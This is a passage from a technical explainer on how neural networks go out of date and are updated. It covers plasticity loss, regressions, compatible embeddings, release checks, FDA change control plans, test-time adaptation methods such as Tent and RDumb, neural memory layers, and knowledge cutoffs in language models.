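Their tasks also change abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that this exaggerates the problem. In one of their tests, a network had to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks. When the labels changed in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. However, the old labels faded until every class was equally likely before the new ones appeared. Training on such labels makes a network less confident, much as shrinking its weights does, so gradual change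 may not be the whole explanation. Liu and Mou also got good results on language tasks by slowly changing the mix of old and new examples, which avoids this objection.

A network can also lose plasticity without abrupt changes in its training data. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of up to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, switching every 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At intervals they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly. So did three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, although the largest of these took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

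They estimate that the decline begins after

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

rounds of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights outside the word tables. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula gives 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to three times the largest model tested. The changes were also small: before its decline, the largest model had improved on its first Vietnamese result by only a little over 1.5%.

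Researchers also disagree about the remedy. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on its base method in simulated robot tasks, which suggests that retaining earlier learning was the harder problem there. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, report that loss of plasticity disappeared in several small tasks when a transformer processed stored examples, without resets or penalties. Künzel, Jaziri and Ramesh (2025), in *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks*, used a modified ReLU and smaller updates to the early layers to match or beat leading methods on paired ImageNet tasks with less computation. The underlying cause of the loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues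 measured inactive units, weight size and patterns of attention, but none of them consistently tracked the decline. Training from scratch avoids the problem, so periodically comparing the updated network with a fresh one is a useful check during any long series of updates.

### Cases that the old weights got right

New weights can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases that the old ones handled correctly. Suppose a team tests both versions on the same 1,000 cases:

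| | New weights right | New weights wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old weights wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the gain is probably real. Only one version is right on 80 of the cases. If the two were equally good, the new weights would be right on about 40 of these, with a standard deviation of 4.5, but they are right on 50. The other 30 are cases that the old weights got right and the new weights get wrong, and they make up more than a third of the remaining errors. Few people may notice these new errors if they are spread thinly over all users, but if they all involve one customer's invoices, the product is broken for that customer.

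Underspecification alone can cause such changes. If two networks trained from different random starts are each wrong on 10% of cases, independently, then replacing one with the other causes new failures on 9% of all cases, which the old network got right. A team can limit this by checking each update against a list of cases that must not fail, and by measuring accuracy separately for each important group of users.

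A model's test score can also fall because its usual answer has changed, even if its ability hasn't. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% between its March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the test contained only primes. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. If the test had contained equal numbers of each, both would have scored 50%. The result therefore showed that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but couldn't show that it had become worse at mathematics. The change would still have broken a program that relied on the old answers.

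### Stored vectors and other dependent parts

Many systems store a network's outputs and compare them with later ones. For instance, a photo search service uses a network to turn each photo into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar photos have similar vectors. It then looks for the stored vectors closest to the vector of the user's photo.

Suppose the old network gives cats the vector (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and the new one does the reverse. If the service installs the new network but keeps the old network's stored vectors, a search with a photo of a cat will return dogs. An ordinary accuracy test of the new network would not reveal this, because each network separates cats from dogs perfectly.

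The direct solution is backfilling, which means recomputing every stored vector. At 1,000 photos a second, a billion photos take about 12 days. To avoid this, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed backward-compatible training, which trains the new network to produce vectors directly comparable with the old ones. A common method, described in *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025), adds a second term to the loss. This term is low when a new vector lies close to old vectors of the same class and far from those of other classes. In the example, it would push the new network to put cats at (1, 0) as before.

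Shen and colleagues report compatibility without a loss of accuracy, but later work did find a loss. If the old network placed cats and foxes close together, a new network that has to match its vectors is less free to separate them. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021) leave the new network unconstrained and convert the old vectors instead. To make the conversion more accurate, they store some extra information about each image when they first process it. Compared with backward-compatible training, retrieval accuracy was 18.1% higher on ImageNet, 5.4% higher on photographs of places and 8.3% higher on faces. The method requires planning because the extra information has to be stored before the update.

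New vectors can also be converted back to the older form. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) trains each new network together with a function that does this, and covers several successive versions. In the cat and dog example, the function would only need to swap the two numbers. Services can also backfill gradually while the search stays in use, as in *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023).

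Classifiers that read a network's internal activations, the outputs of its hidden units, are even more fragile. For example, a company might train a small classifier to detect requests for dangerous information from a language model's activations. If the classifier relied on unit 7 and an update swapped units 7 and 8 along with all their connections, the language model would give exactly the same answers as before, but the classifier would be reading the wrong unit. Keeping the output vectors compatible doesn't prevent this. The company has to keep the classifier's labelled examples, run them through the new network and retrain the classifier.

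An update can break alarm thresholds in the same way. If the new weights produce slightly higher risk estimates for every patient in a hospital, the number of alarms rises.

### Checks before and during release

Running the old and new weights side by side reveals many of these problems before they affect anyone. Both process the same live inputs, but the system acts only on the old weights' answers. This also tests the live data feed. If there are only two possible answers, the team can find out which version is more accurate by labeling only the cases where they disagree, which is 80 cases instead of 1,000 in the earlier table.

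A staged release gives the new weights to a small, randomly chosen share of users and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a side-by-side run, it shows how people react to the new answers. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new weights. A fault that affects one request in 500 will appear about twice a day. A fault that affects one in 100,000 will appear about once in 100 days, so it will probably go unnoticed until the release is much wider. If outcomes arrive months late, as in lending, early stages can reveal software faults and odd answers but not a rise in defaults.

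If a fault appears after an update, the team can roll back to the old weights, provided it has kept everything used with them, including the preprocessing code, thresholds, stored vectors and dependent classifiers. A service that has overwritten its old vectors can't roll back quickly, even if it still has the old weights. Rollback also doesn't correct wrong decisions already made, and the restored weights continue to go out of date.

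These checks delay every update. In the earlier example, where the daily cost of staleness rises by $2 for each day of the weights' age, two weeks of checks add $28 to the average daily cost. A single bad release can easily cost more than skipping the checks would save, but the delay is a reason to automate them.

### Changes to medical models in the United States

A manufacturer may also need the regulator's permission to update a neural network in a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a new marketing application when a manufacturer changes a device, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. It therefore allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

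The FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The version current in early 2026 dates from 18 August 2025, the date given by Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

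- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices substantially equivalent to existing ones, De Novo classification for new types of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it sets out labelling and quality-system duties and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

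For example, the maker of a network that detects lung nodules might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from additional hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many nodules as the current one on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. It could also describe how the maker would withdraw a faulty version. Retraining within those limits would need no new application. Using the same network to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan.

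## Networks whose weights change during use

Some networks' weights keep changing between releases, and nobody checks each new version. Incremental updates use correct answers, which may arrive late or never. Test-time adaptation uses only the incoming inputs, so it can adjust a network to fog on a camera within seconds. But without correct answers, it can't measure whether a change has made the network better or worse.

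### How Tent changes the weights

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a method that many later ones build on. It applies to classifiers with normalization layers. Such a layer takes a feature, for instance how strongly part of an image resembles a vertical edge, and computes

output = γ × (input − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, γ is a scale and β is a shift. An ordinary classifier keeps all four numbers fixed after training. Tent recalculates μ and σ from each incoming batch and continues to train γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the weights. The other weights stay frozen.

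Training needs a loss, and Tent uses the entropy of the network's own predictions:

H = −(the sum over all classes c of p_c ln p_c),

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0 when the network is certain. Tent repeats these steps:

1. Recalculate μ and σ, and classify the batch with the current γ and β.
2. Compute the average entropy of the predictions.
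3. Move every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Use the new values for the next batch.

The rationale is that confident predictions are more often right, as Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted images.

Suppose a network classifies images as cats or dogs using a single normalized feature x. Its score is z = γx + β, and the probability of a cat is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy is −z p(1 − p)x with respect to γ and −z p(1 − p) with respect to β. If γ = 1, β = 0 and an image has x = 1, then p is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58. Both slopes are about −0.2, so a gradient descent step of size 1 raises γ to 1.2 and β to 0.2. The probability of a cat rises to 0.80 and the entropy falls to 0.50.

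The step is the same whether the image shows a cat or a dog, because the formula does not include the correct answer. It improves the prediction if the image shows a cat, but if the image shows a dog, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.27 to 0.20.

Tent often works well over short periods. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of this gain came from recalculating μ and σ, which alone lowered the error rate to 17.3%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculation alone. But when the network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

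### How errors reinforce themselves

Wang and colleagues note that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the class that already has the most. Tent is designed to avoid this by using the same γ and β for a whole batch, but a trivial solution is still possible for a batch.

Suppose a batch contains five cats and five dogs, and fog makes one of the dogs look like a cat. Six images have a score of 0.5, which means "cat", and four have a score of −0.5, which means "dog". In this simplified example, adaptation changes only b, a number added to every score. Raising b makes the six "cat" answers more confident, and lowering it does the same for the four "dog" answers. Because there are more "cat" answers, b rises. This moves the four "dog" scores closer to zero, where the entropy curve is flat, so they have less influence on the next step.

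If the same batch repeats with a step size of 1, no answer changes for the first nine steps. On the tenth, b passes 0.5 and the network labels all ten images as cats. Accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while average entropy improves from 0.66 to 0.61.

If the images were clear, with scores of 5 and −5, b would settle at about 0.25 and no answer would change. The entropy of a very confident prediction is also almost flat, so the six would soon stop outweighing the others in their effect on b.

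In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied a two-class model with a normalization layer and found that adaptation could either stay accurate or eventually fail. With moderate noise, accuracy reached a high level and stayed there. With stronger noise in a direction unrelated to the classes, accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model came to use the noise to make confident predictions. The adapted weights also grew, but in a real network this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size is a poor early warning.

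### A test with 7.5 million images per run

Adaptation collapse occurs when an adapting network is less accurate than the same network left unchanged. To test for it, Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions, or CCC. It applies two kinds of damage, such as blur and snow, to each ImageNet photograph, and gradually reduces one while increasing the other. They chose the path between corruptions so that ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, would keep roughly the same accuracy if its weights stayed fixed.

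The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, on which the unchanged network gets about 34%, 17% and 2% of images right. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orderings and three speeds of change. Each run contains 7.5 million images, which gives about 117,000 updates with batches of 64.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent and includes an earlier benchmark of 750,000 images for comparison. ETA is a version of Tent that ignores uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty, similar to elastic weight consolidation, that keeps the weights near their original values. RDumb uses ETA's loss but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps.

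| Method | Earlier benchmark | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the medium level, recalculating μ and σ raised accuracy by more than ten points, but training γ and β with Tent then erased that gain and most of the original accuracy. ETA reached 1.1%, while RDumb, which adds resets to ETA, reached 38.9%.

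Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions that Press and colleagues had set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on these corruptions was similar with resets every 500 steps (46.0%), 1,000 steps (46.7%) and 2,000 steps (46.4%). It dropped to 42.1% with resets every 125 steps because the network spent too much of its time readapting.

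EATA was the only earlier method with trained weights that beat the unchanged ResNet-50 on all three levels. But it collapsed with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on the medium level, against 42.0% for the unchanged network and 50.2% for RDumb. RDumb, which resets the weights, can also do worse than an unchanged network. On the hard level, a Swin transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% unchanged.

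### Why shorter tests missed the collapse

Researchers originally tested these methods on one type and severity of corruption at a time. They restarted from the pretrained weights for each test, so damage could not build up from one test to the next.

The earlier benchmark in the table joined 15 corruptions into one sequence. That was long enough to reveal Tent's failure, but ETA showed no sign of failing. Another method, CoTTA, was losing accuracy by the end but was still ahead of the unchanged network, so it was unclear whether its accuracy would level off. On the medium level of CCC, CoTTA averaged 7.7% accuracy, below the unchanged network's 17.3%.

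Some corruptions in the earlier benchmark were also much harder than others, so accuracy rose and fell for reasons unrelated to adaptation. These swings made a slow decline difficult to see. CCC avoids this problem by keeping difficulty nearly constant.

A long test can still miss collapse if the task is too easy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which have only ten classes, Tent did not collapse even after 100 million images.

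### Choosing when and where to reset

A fixed interval can discard useful adaptation or let damage build up for too long. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead reset when the network's answers become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, they average the images' class scores, convert the averages to probabilities p̂_c, and compute

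C_t = the sum over all classes c of p̂_c ln p̂_c.

This is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, C_t is −6.9 if all are equally likely, −2.3 if ten classes share the probability equally, and 0 if one class has all of it. A reset occurs when C_t exceeds C̄_{t−1}, a running average of earlier values. The share of layers to reset is

r_t = r_0 + λ_r(C_t − C̄_{t−1}),

up to a maximum of 1, where r_0 is the minimum share and λ_r determines how fast the share grows. The reset starts from the output end, because wrong labels tend to damage the last layers first. In a network with 15 layers, an r_t of 0.5 resets the last eight.

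To recover useful knowledge after a reset, Lim and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

λ_F × the sum over all adaptable weights i of F̄_i(θ_i − θ̄_i)².

The penalty has the same form as elastic weight consolidation, with F̄_i as the importance of weight i. But it pulls important weights back towards θ̄_i, the average of their values during earlier adaptation, rather than towards their original values. Within each period between resets, every step counts equally. An average that favoured recent steps would give the most influence to the weights just before a reset, which are the most likely to be damaged. The penalty grows with the share of images on which the adapted and original networks disagree.

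The next table shows percentage accuracy on CCC. All the adapting versions use ROID, a 2024 method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Network and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unchanged | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50, ROID with periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-50, ROID with selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |
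| Vision transformer, unchanged | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| Vision transformer, ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| Vision transformer, ROID with periodic resets | 60.6 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
| Vision transformer, ROID with selective resets | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

Selective resets helped most on the hard level, where they raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.8 points over periodic resets. The gain was only 2.4 points for ViT-B-16, a larger pretrained vision transformer. With ViT-B-16, a 2025 method called REM did better on the easy and medium levels, with 66.2% and 58.0% accuracy, but it fell to 11.0% on the hard level, below the unchanged network's accuracy.

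Choosing when to reset and which layers to reset contributed more than the penalty. In a test on one sequence per level, the full method scored 21.4% on the hard level. It scored 20.2% without the penalty, 17.2% with resets at a fixed interval, and 16.0% when every reset covered all the layers.

The method also has an advantage when earlier conditions return. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four corruptions 20 times. Between the first and last repetitions, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0% with selective resets, compared with 35.6% to 35.8% with periodic resets. When they varied the length of each corruption at random on a hard CCC sequence, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets raised it to 21.6%.

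A batch that actually contains mostly one class can also trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues found that these false alarms did no harm in their test and that having more of them improved accuracy, probably because such a batch is a poor basis for an update. They tuned the method on a small part of the hard level, which may have given it an advantage at that level.

In all these tests the damage changes how a photograph looks but not what it shows, so the correct answer stays the same. Test-time adaptation can't adjust to concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in worlds A and B of the earlier lending example.

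### Weights that store what a model has just read

Changing weights during use can also reduce the computation a language model needs for long texts. A standard transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, a process called attention, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A neural memory layer instead stores the text in the weights of a small network, which keeps the computation per token constant.

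Microsoft Research's *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) describes an early example, a network that stores associations between keys and values and can replace them as it reads. When the network read in a story that Daniel had moved to the hallway and later that he had gone to the garden, it replaced the link between "Daniel" and "hallway" with one between "Daniel" and "garden".

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, developed test-time-training layers for language models. For each token x_t, fixed matrices produce a key k_t and a value v_t. The layer then takes a training step that makes its small network better at predicting the value from the key:

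W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t), with ℓ = ‖f(k_t; W) − v_t‖²,

where W_t is the small network's weights after token t, f is its output, η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. Unlike Tent's entropy, this loss has a definite target for every token, so greater confidence alone does not reduce it.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added momentum and forgetting. With M_t as the memory's weights, the update is

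M_t = (1 − α_t)M_{t−1} + S_t,

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t).

The gradient is large when a token is surprising, meaning that the memory predicts its value badly. The term η_t S_{t−1} carries some of this effect to the following tokens, which may belong to the same event. The term α_t is the share of the old memory that the layer erases.

Suppose the memory is a single weight M, currently 10, and the new value for the same key is 20. The loss is (M − 20)², so its slope at M = 10 is −20. With θ = 0.25 and no momentum, S is 5. If α is 0.1, the new weight is 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 14, compared with 15 without forgetting.

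Even slight forgetting adds up over a long text. If α were always 0.001 and nothing refreshed an item, 37% of it would remain after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. Titans therefore computes α separately for each token, so the memory can keep almost everything during one passage and be cleared when the subject changes.

These changes normally last for only one sequence. Sun and colleagues start every sequence from the same weights, W_0, which they set during ordinary training, so errors in one sequence do not affect the next. Titans likewise separates the memory, which changes as the model reads, from the rest of the network, which stays fixed after training.

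### What the tests on long sequences show

Sun and colleagues used books to test models with up to 1.3 billion weights. With the new layers, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, kept falling throughout 32,000 tokens, but in Mamba, a competing model with a fixed-size memory, it stopped improving after 16,000. The new layers could still be slow in practice, especially when the memory was a two-layer network.

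Lower perplexity does not guarantee that a model can recall a particular detail. Behrouz and colleagues tested recall by hiding a piece of information in a long distracting text and asking models to retrieve it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hardest of three versions of the test, for small models trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
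|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time-training layers | 78.8 | 28.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba 2 | 42.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory only | 90.4 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory and attention | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

Forgetting was important to the design, since removing it lowered the memory-only model's accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%. Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans works on more than two million tokens with better accuracy than competing models, and that it outperforms much larger models on a task that requires combining scattered facts. Some of those comparisons put a version of Titans trained for the task against general models such as GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of which is better at reading long texts in general.

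*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) tested a larger model, with three billion weights. The model keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, starting from weights chosen to make this work well. Its loss improved with longer texts in the same way as that of a transformer with full attention, and it was 2.7 times faster than the transformer at 128,000 tokens. Because the loss is an average over many tokens, this result doesn't show how well the model recalls exact details.

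Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested Titans independently in *Titans Revisited* and got less favourable results. They had to write their own version because the original code was not public. When the task was to fill in missing words, the memory raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.5%, but an ordinary transformer scored 5.6%. The memory also helped in film recommendations, but an established model still did better. The inputs were only 128 to 512 tokens long, so these results do not contradict the ones on long texts.

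Di Nepi and colleagues also tried to make the memory learn over a longer period by freezing the rest of the network and continuing to update the memory on news articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes through the data, then slowly fell. This may be because the frozen matrices that produce the keys and values no longer suited the changed memory. This was a single small experiment, but it suggests that a memory that works within one document will not necessarily accumulate knowledge over months of use.

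### A tested state to return to

Most of the methods that limit collapse need a copy of the original weights. RDumb restores all of them and Lim and colleagues restore some, while EATA and ROID keep the network close to them. The copy takes little memory when few weights change. For example, if Tent changes fewer than 1% of a network's 25 million weights, the originals of those weights take up less than one megabyte at four bytes each.

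The original weights are valuable because the team has tested them against known correct answers. After the first update, those test results describe a network no longer in use. Later versions depend on which inputs arrived and in what order, so two servers that start with the same weights but receive different images will gradually end up with different weights. To reproduce an old decision, the team needs either the weights from that moment or every input since the last known state. Side-by-side runs and staged releases are also much less useful, because the network keeps changing after it passes the check.

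Saving a recent version of the weights is not enough to recover from a collapse. In the example with cats and dogs, the weights after nine steps still give the same answers as the original weights, so they would pass an accuracy test on that batch. But if the team restored them after a collapse and let adaptation continue, the network would collapse again on the next step.

Returning a network to its original weights undoes only the damage caused by adaptation, and on the hard level of CCC, the network's accuracy with those weights was only 1.5%. A network that adapts during use therefore still needs retraining, and each retrained version that passes its tests can replace the previous one as the version to return to.

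## Language models as dated stores of facts

A language model's weights store both lasting facts, such as the boiling point of water, and temporary ones, such as the name of a mayor. Nothing in the weights marks a fact as lasting or temporary.

### How next-word training stores facts

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The mayor of Millbrook is Anna Reed". During training, the network receives "The mayor of Millbrook is" and has to predict "Anna". The loss for this prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to "Anna". The loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Each training step on this sentence adjusts the weights to raise p, and after enough repetitions the network completes the sentence correctly.

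The loss measures how well the network predicts its training text, regardless of when the text was written. Suppose 900 documents name Reed as mayor and 100 newer ones name her successor, Omar Diaz. If nothing else in the documents distinguishes the two groups, the average loss is lowest when the network gives Reed a probability of 90% and Diaz 10%. The network will then usually name Reed, even though its training data include the newer documents.

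Dates in the text can help only if the network learns to use them. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies of people whose employers and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the records in random order could answer questions about any year, while those trained in date order did well on the years they had just been trained on and poorly on the others, even when every record began with its year. Neighbouring records of a person usually agree when they are in date order, so the year adds almost nothing to the prediction. Random order places conflicting records close together, and only the year explains the difference between them.

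### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, show that this date can be years too late for a particular source. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best, and estimate it as follows:

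1. Collect the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the opening of every version.
3. Average the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

The method needs no access to the training data, but Cheng and colleagues chose models with public or well-described data so they could check the results.

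| Model | Wikipedia text in its training data | Best-fitting version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | A copy from March 2020, included three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | A copy from March 2023, plus pages in web crawls | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None from Wikipedia's own site | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's result has two causes. New web crawls contain many old pages, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other sites, and the programs developers use to remove duplicates often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023, so they outnumbered those from the recent copy. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's site, but its articles still came in through other sites.

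Repetition can also help a developer. Pythia's effective cutoff sharply matched March 2020 because its training data contained three copies of that month's Wikipedia. A version trained without those duplicates had a vaguer and earlier effective cutoff.

Questioning a model tests its knowledge of a particular fact more directly than measuring perplexity, which shows which version of a page the model fits best. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models with questions about dated events and looks for the point where their answers get worse. Answers from xAI's Grok-4 stayed good for events from early 2021 to late 2024. For later events, quality fell and refusals rose sharply, so the benchmark puts the model's earliest probable cutoff in late 2024. Refusals complicate such estimates because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a chosen date, even if its weights contain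 the answers.

### Three ways to be out of date

A language model can fail on current questions for different reasons:

- A fact has changed. The model names Reed, who was mayor until last year. This is concept drift.
- An event took place after the training data end. The weights contain no record of who won last month's election, so the model has to refuse, guess or invent an answer.
- Language or topics have shifted. New products, slang and subjects appear, and the model predicts and interprets text less well even when it lacks no particular fact.

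Early measurements did not separate these three failures, because all three raise perplexity. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues found that the perplexity of the language model Transformer-XL rose on news and scientific text written after its training period, and rose further as the gap in years grew. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), Dai, Teehan and Ren point out that a rise in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean worse performance on a practical task.

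Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated this kind of measurement with a better comparison. For each year in three large collections of web text, they trained a separate model with 411 million weights. They then computed

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. Both models face the same test, so this is staleness and not a change in difficulty. It grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t. It was also larger when an older model met newer text than when a newer model met older text, which is unfortunate, because models in use always face newer text.

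Some of this drift comes from how the text was gathered. The sharpest change in all three collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that supplies their web pages, widened its coverage. The number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A model can therefore lose accuracy on new web text partly because the crawler collects pages from different sites.

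### A test built from daily news

Dai and colleagues built Daily Oracle, a growing test, to measure practical performance. Every day a program picks six news articles, and OpenAI's GPT models turn them into questions worded as predictions, such as which streaming service will carry a certain film by May 2024. The program then discards questions that fail checks for clarity, correctness and leaked answers. The published results use 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from 2020 to 2024.

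A model may have learned in training how an event before its cutoff turned out, but it has to predict the outcome of a later event. Over the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, where guessing gets 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for the five models with known cutoffs. The last two columns give the average change from one year to the next, as a percentage of the earlier accuracy.

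| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Yearly change before cutoff | Yearly change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 74.3% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 66.8% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 44.4% | 43.1% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 50.7% | 47.0% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
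| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 46.8% | 43.3% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in only six of ten comparisons across both kinds of question. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell much faster after its cutoff, but its true/false accuracy fell more slowly (2.0% a year, compared with 5.8% before). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the data end eight months after the cutoff, so every yearly comparison after the cutoff starts from a date before it. The 11.8% figure therefore measures the drop across the cutoff and does not show how accuracy changes later.

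Most models' performance also began to decline before their cutoffs. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that this explains the gradual decline, and the explanation also fits the early effective cutoffs that Cheng and colleagues found.

The declines also had causes other than missing facts. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed Mixtral-8x7B down to 36% on true/false questions in 2024, well below chance. After September 2024, they also changed the GPT models that write the questions, which may have changed the difficulty. They had no freshly trained version of any model for comparison, so the declines can't be attributed to staleness alone.

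### Questions that do not age

Some test scores don't fall after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's language model o4-mini to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025 into 1,643 problems that each need at least five steps of reasoning. They tested eight models on problems from before and after each model's cutoff. Average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on the problems from after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.8.

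Another test used fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of papers of the same kind. Accuracy on these questions usually fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models and 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones.

A theorem is a lasting rule, like y = x² in the earlier example, so a model that can derive the answer doesn't need recent training data. Filling a blank in an abstract depends more on having seen the abstract. A model trained on it has an advantage that resembles leakage, and losing that advantage partly explains the fall after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues found support for this in OLMo2-7B, a model with public training data. For 40 papers known to be in those data, they estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning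 problems.

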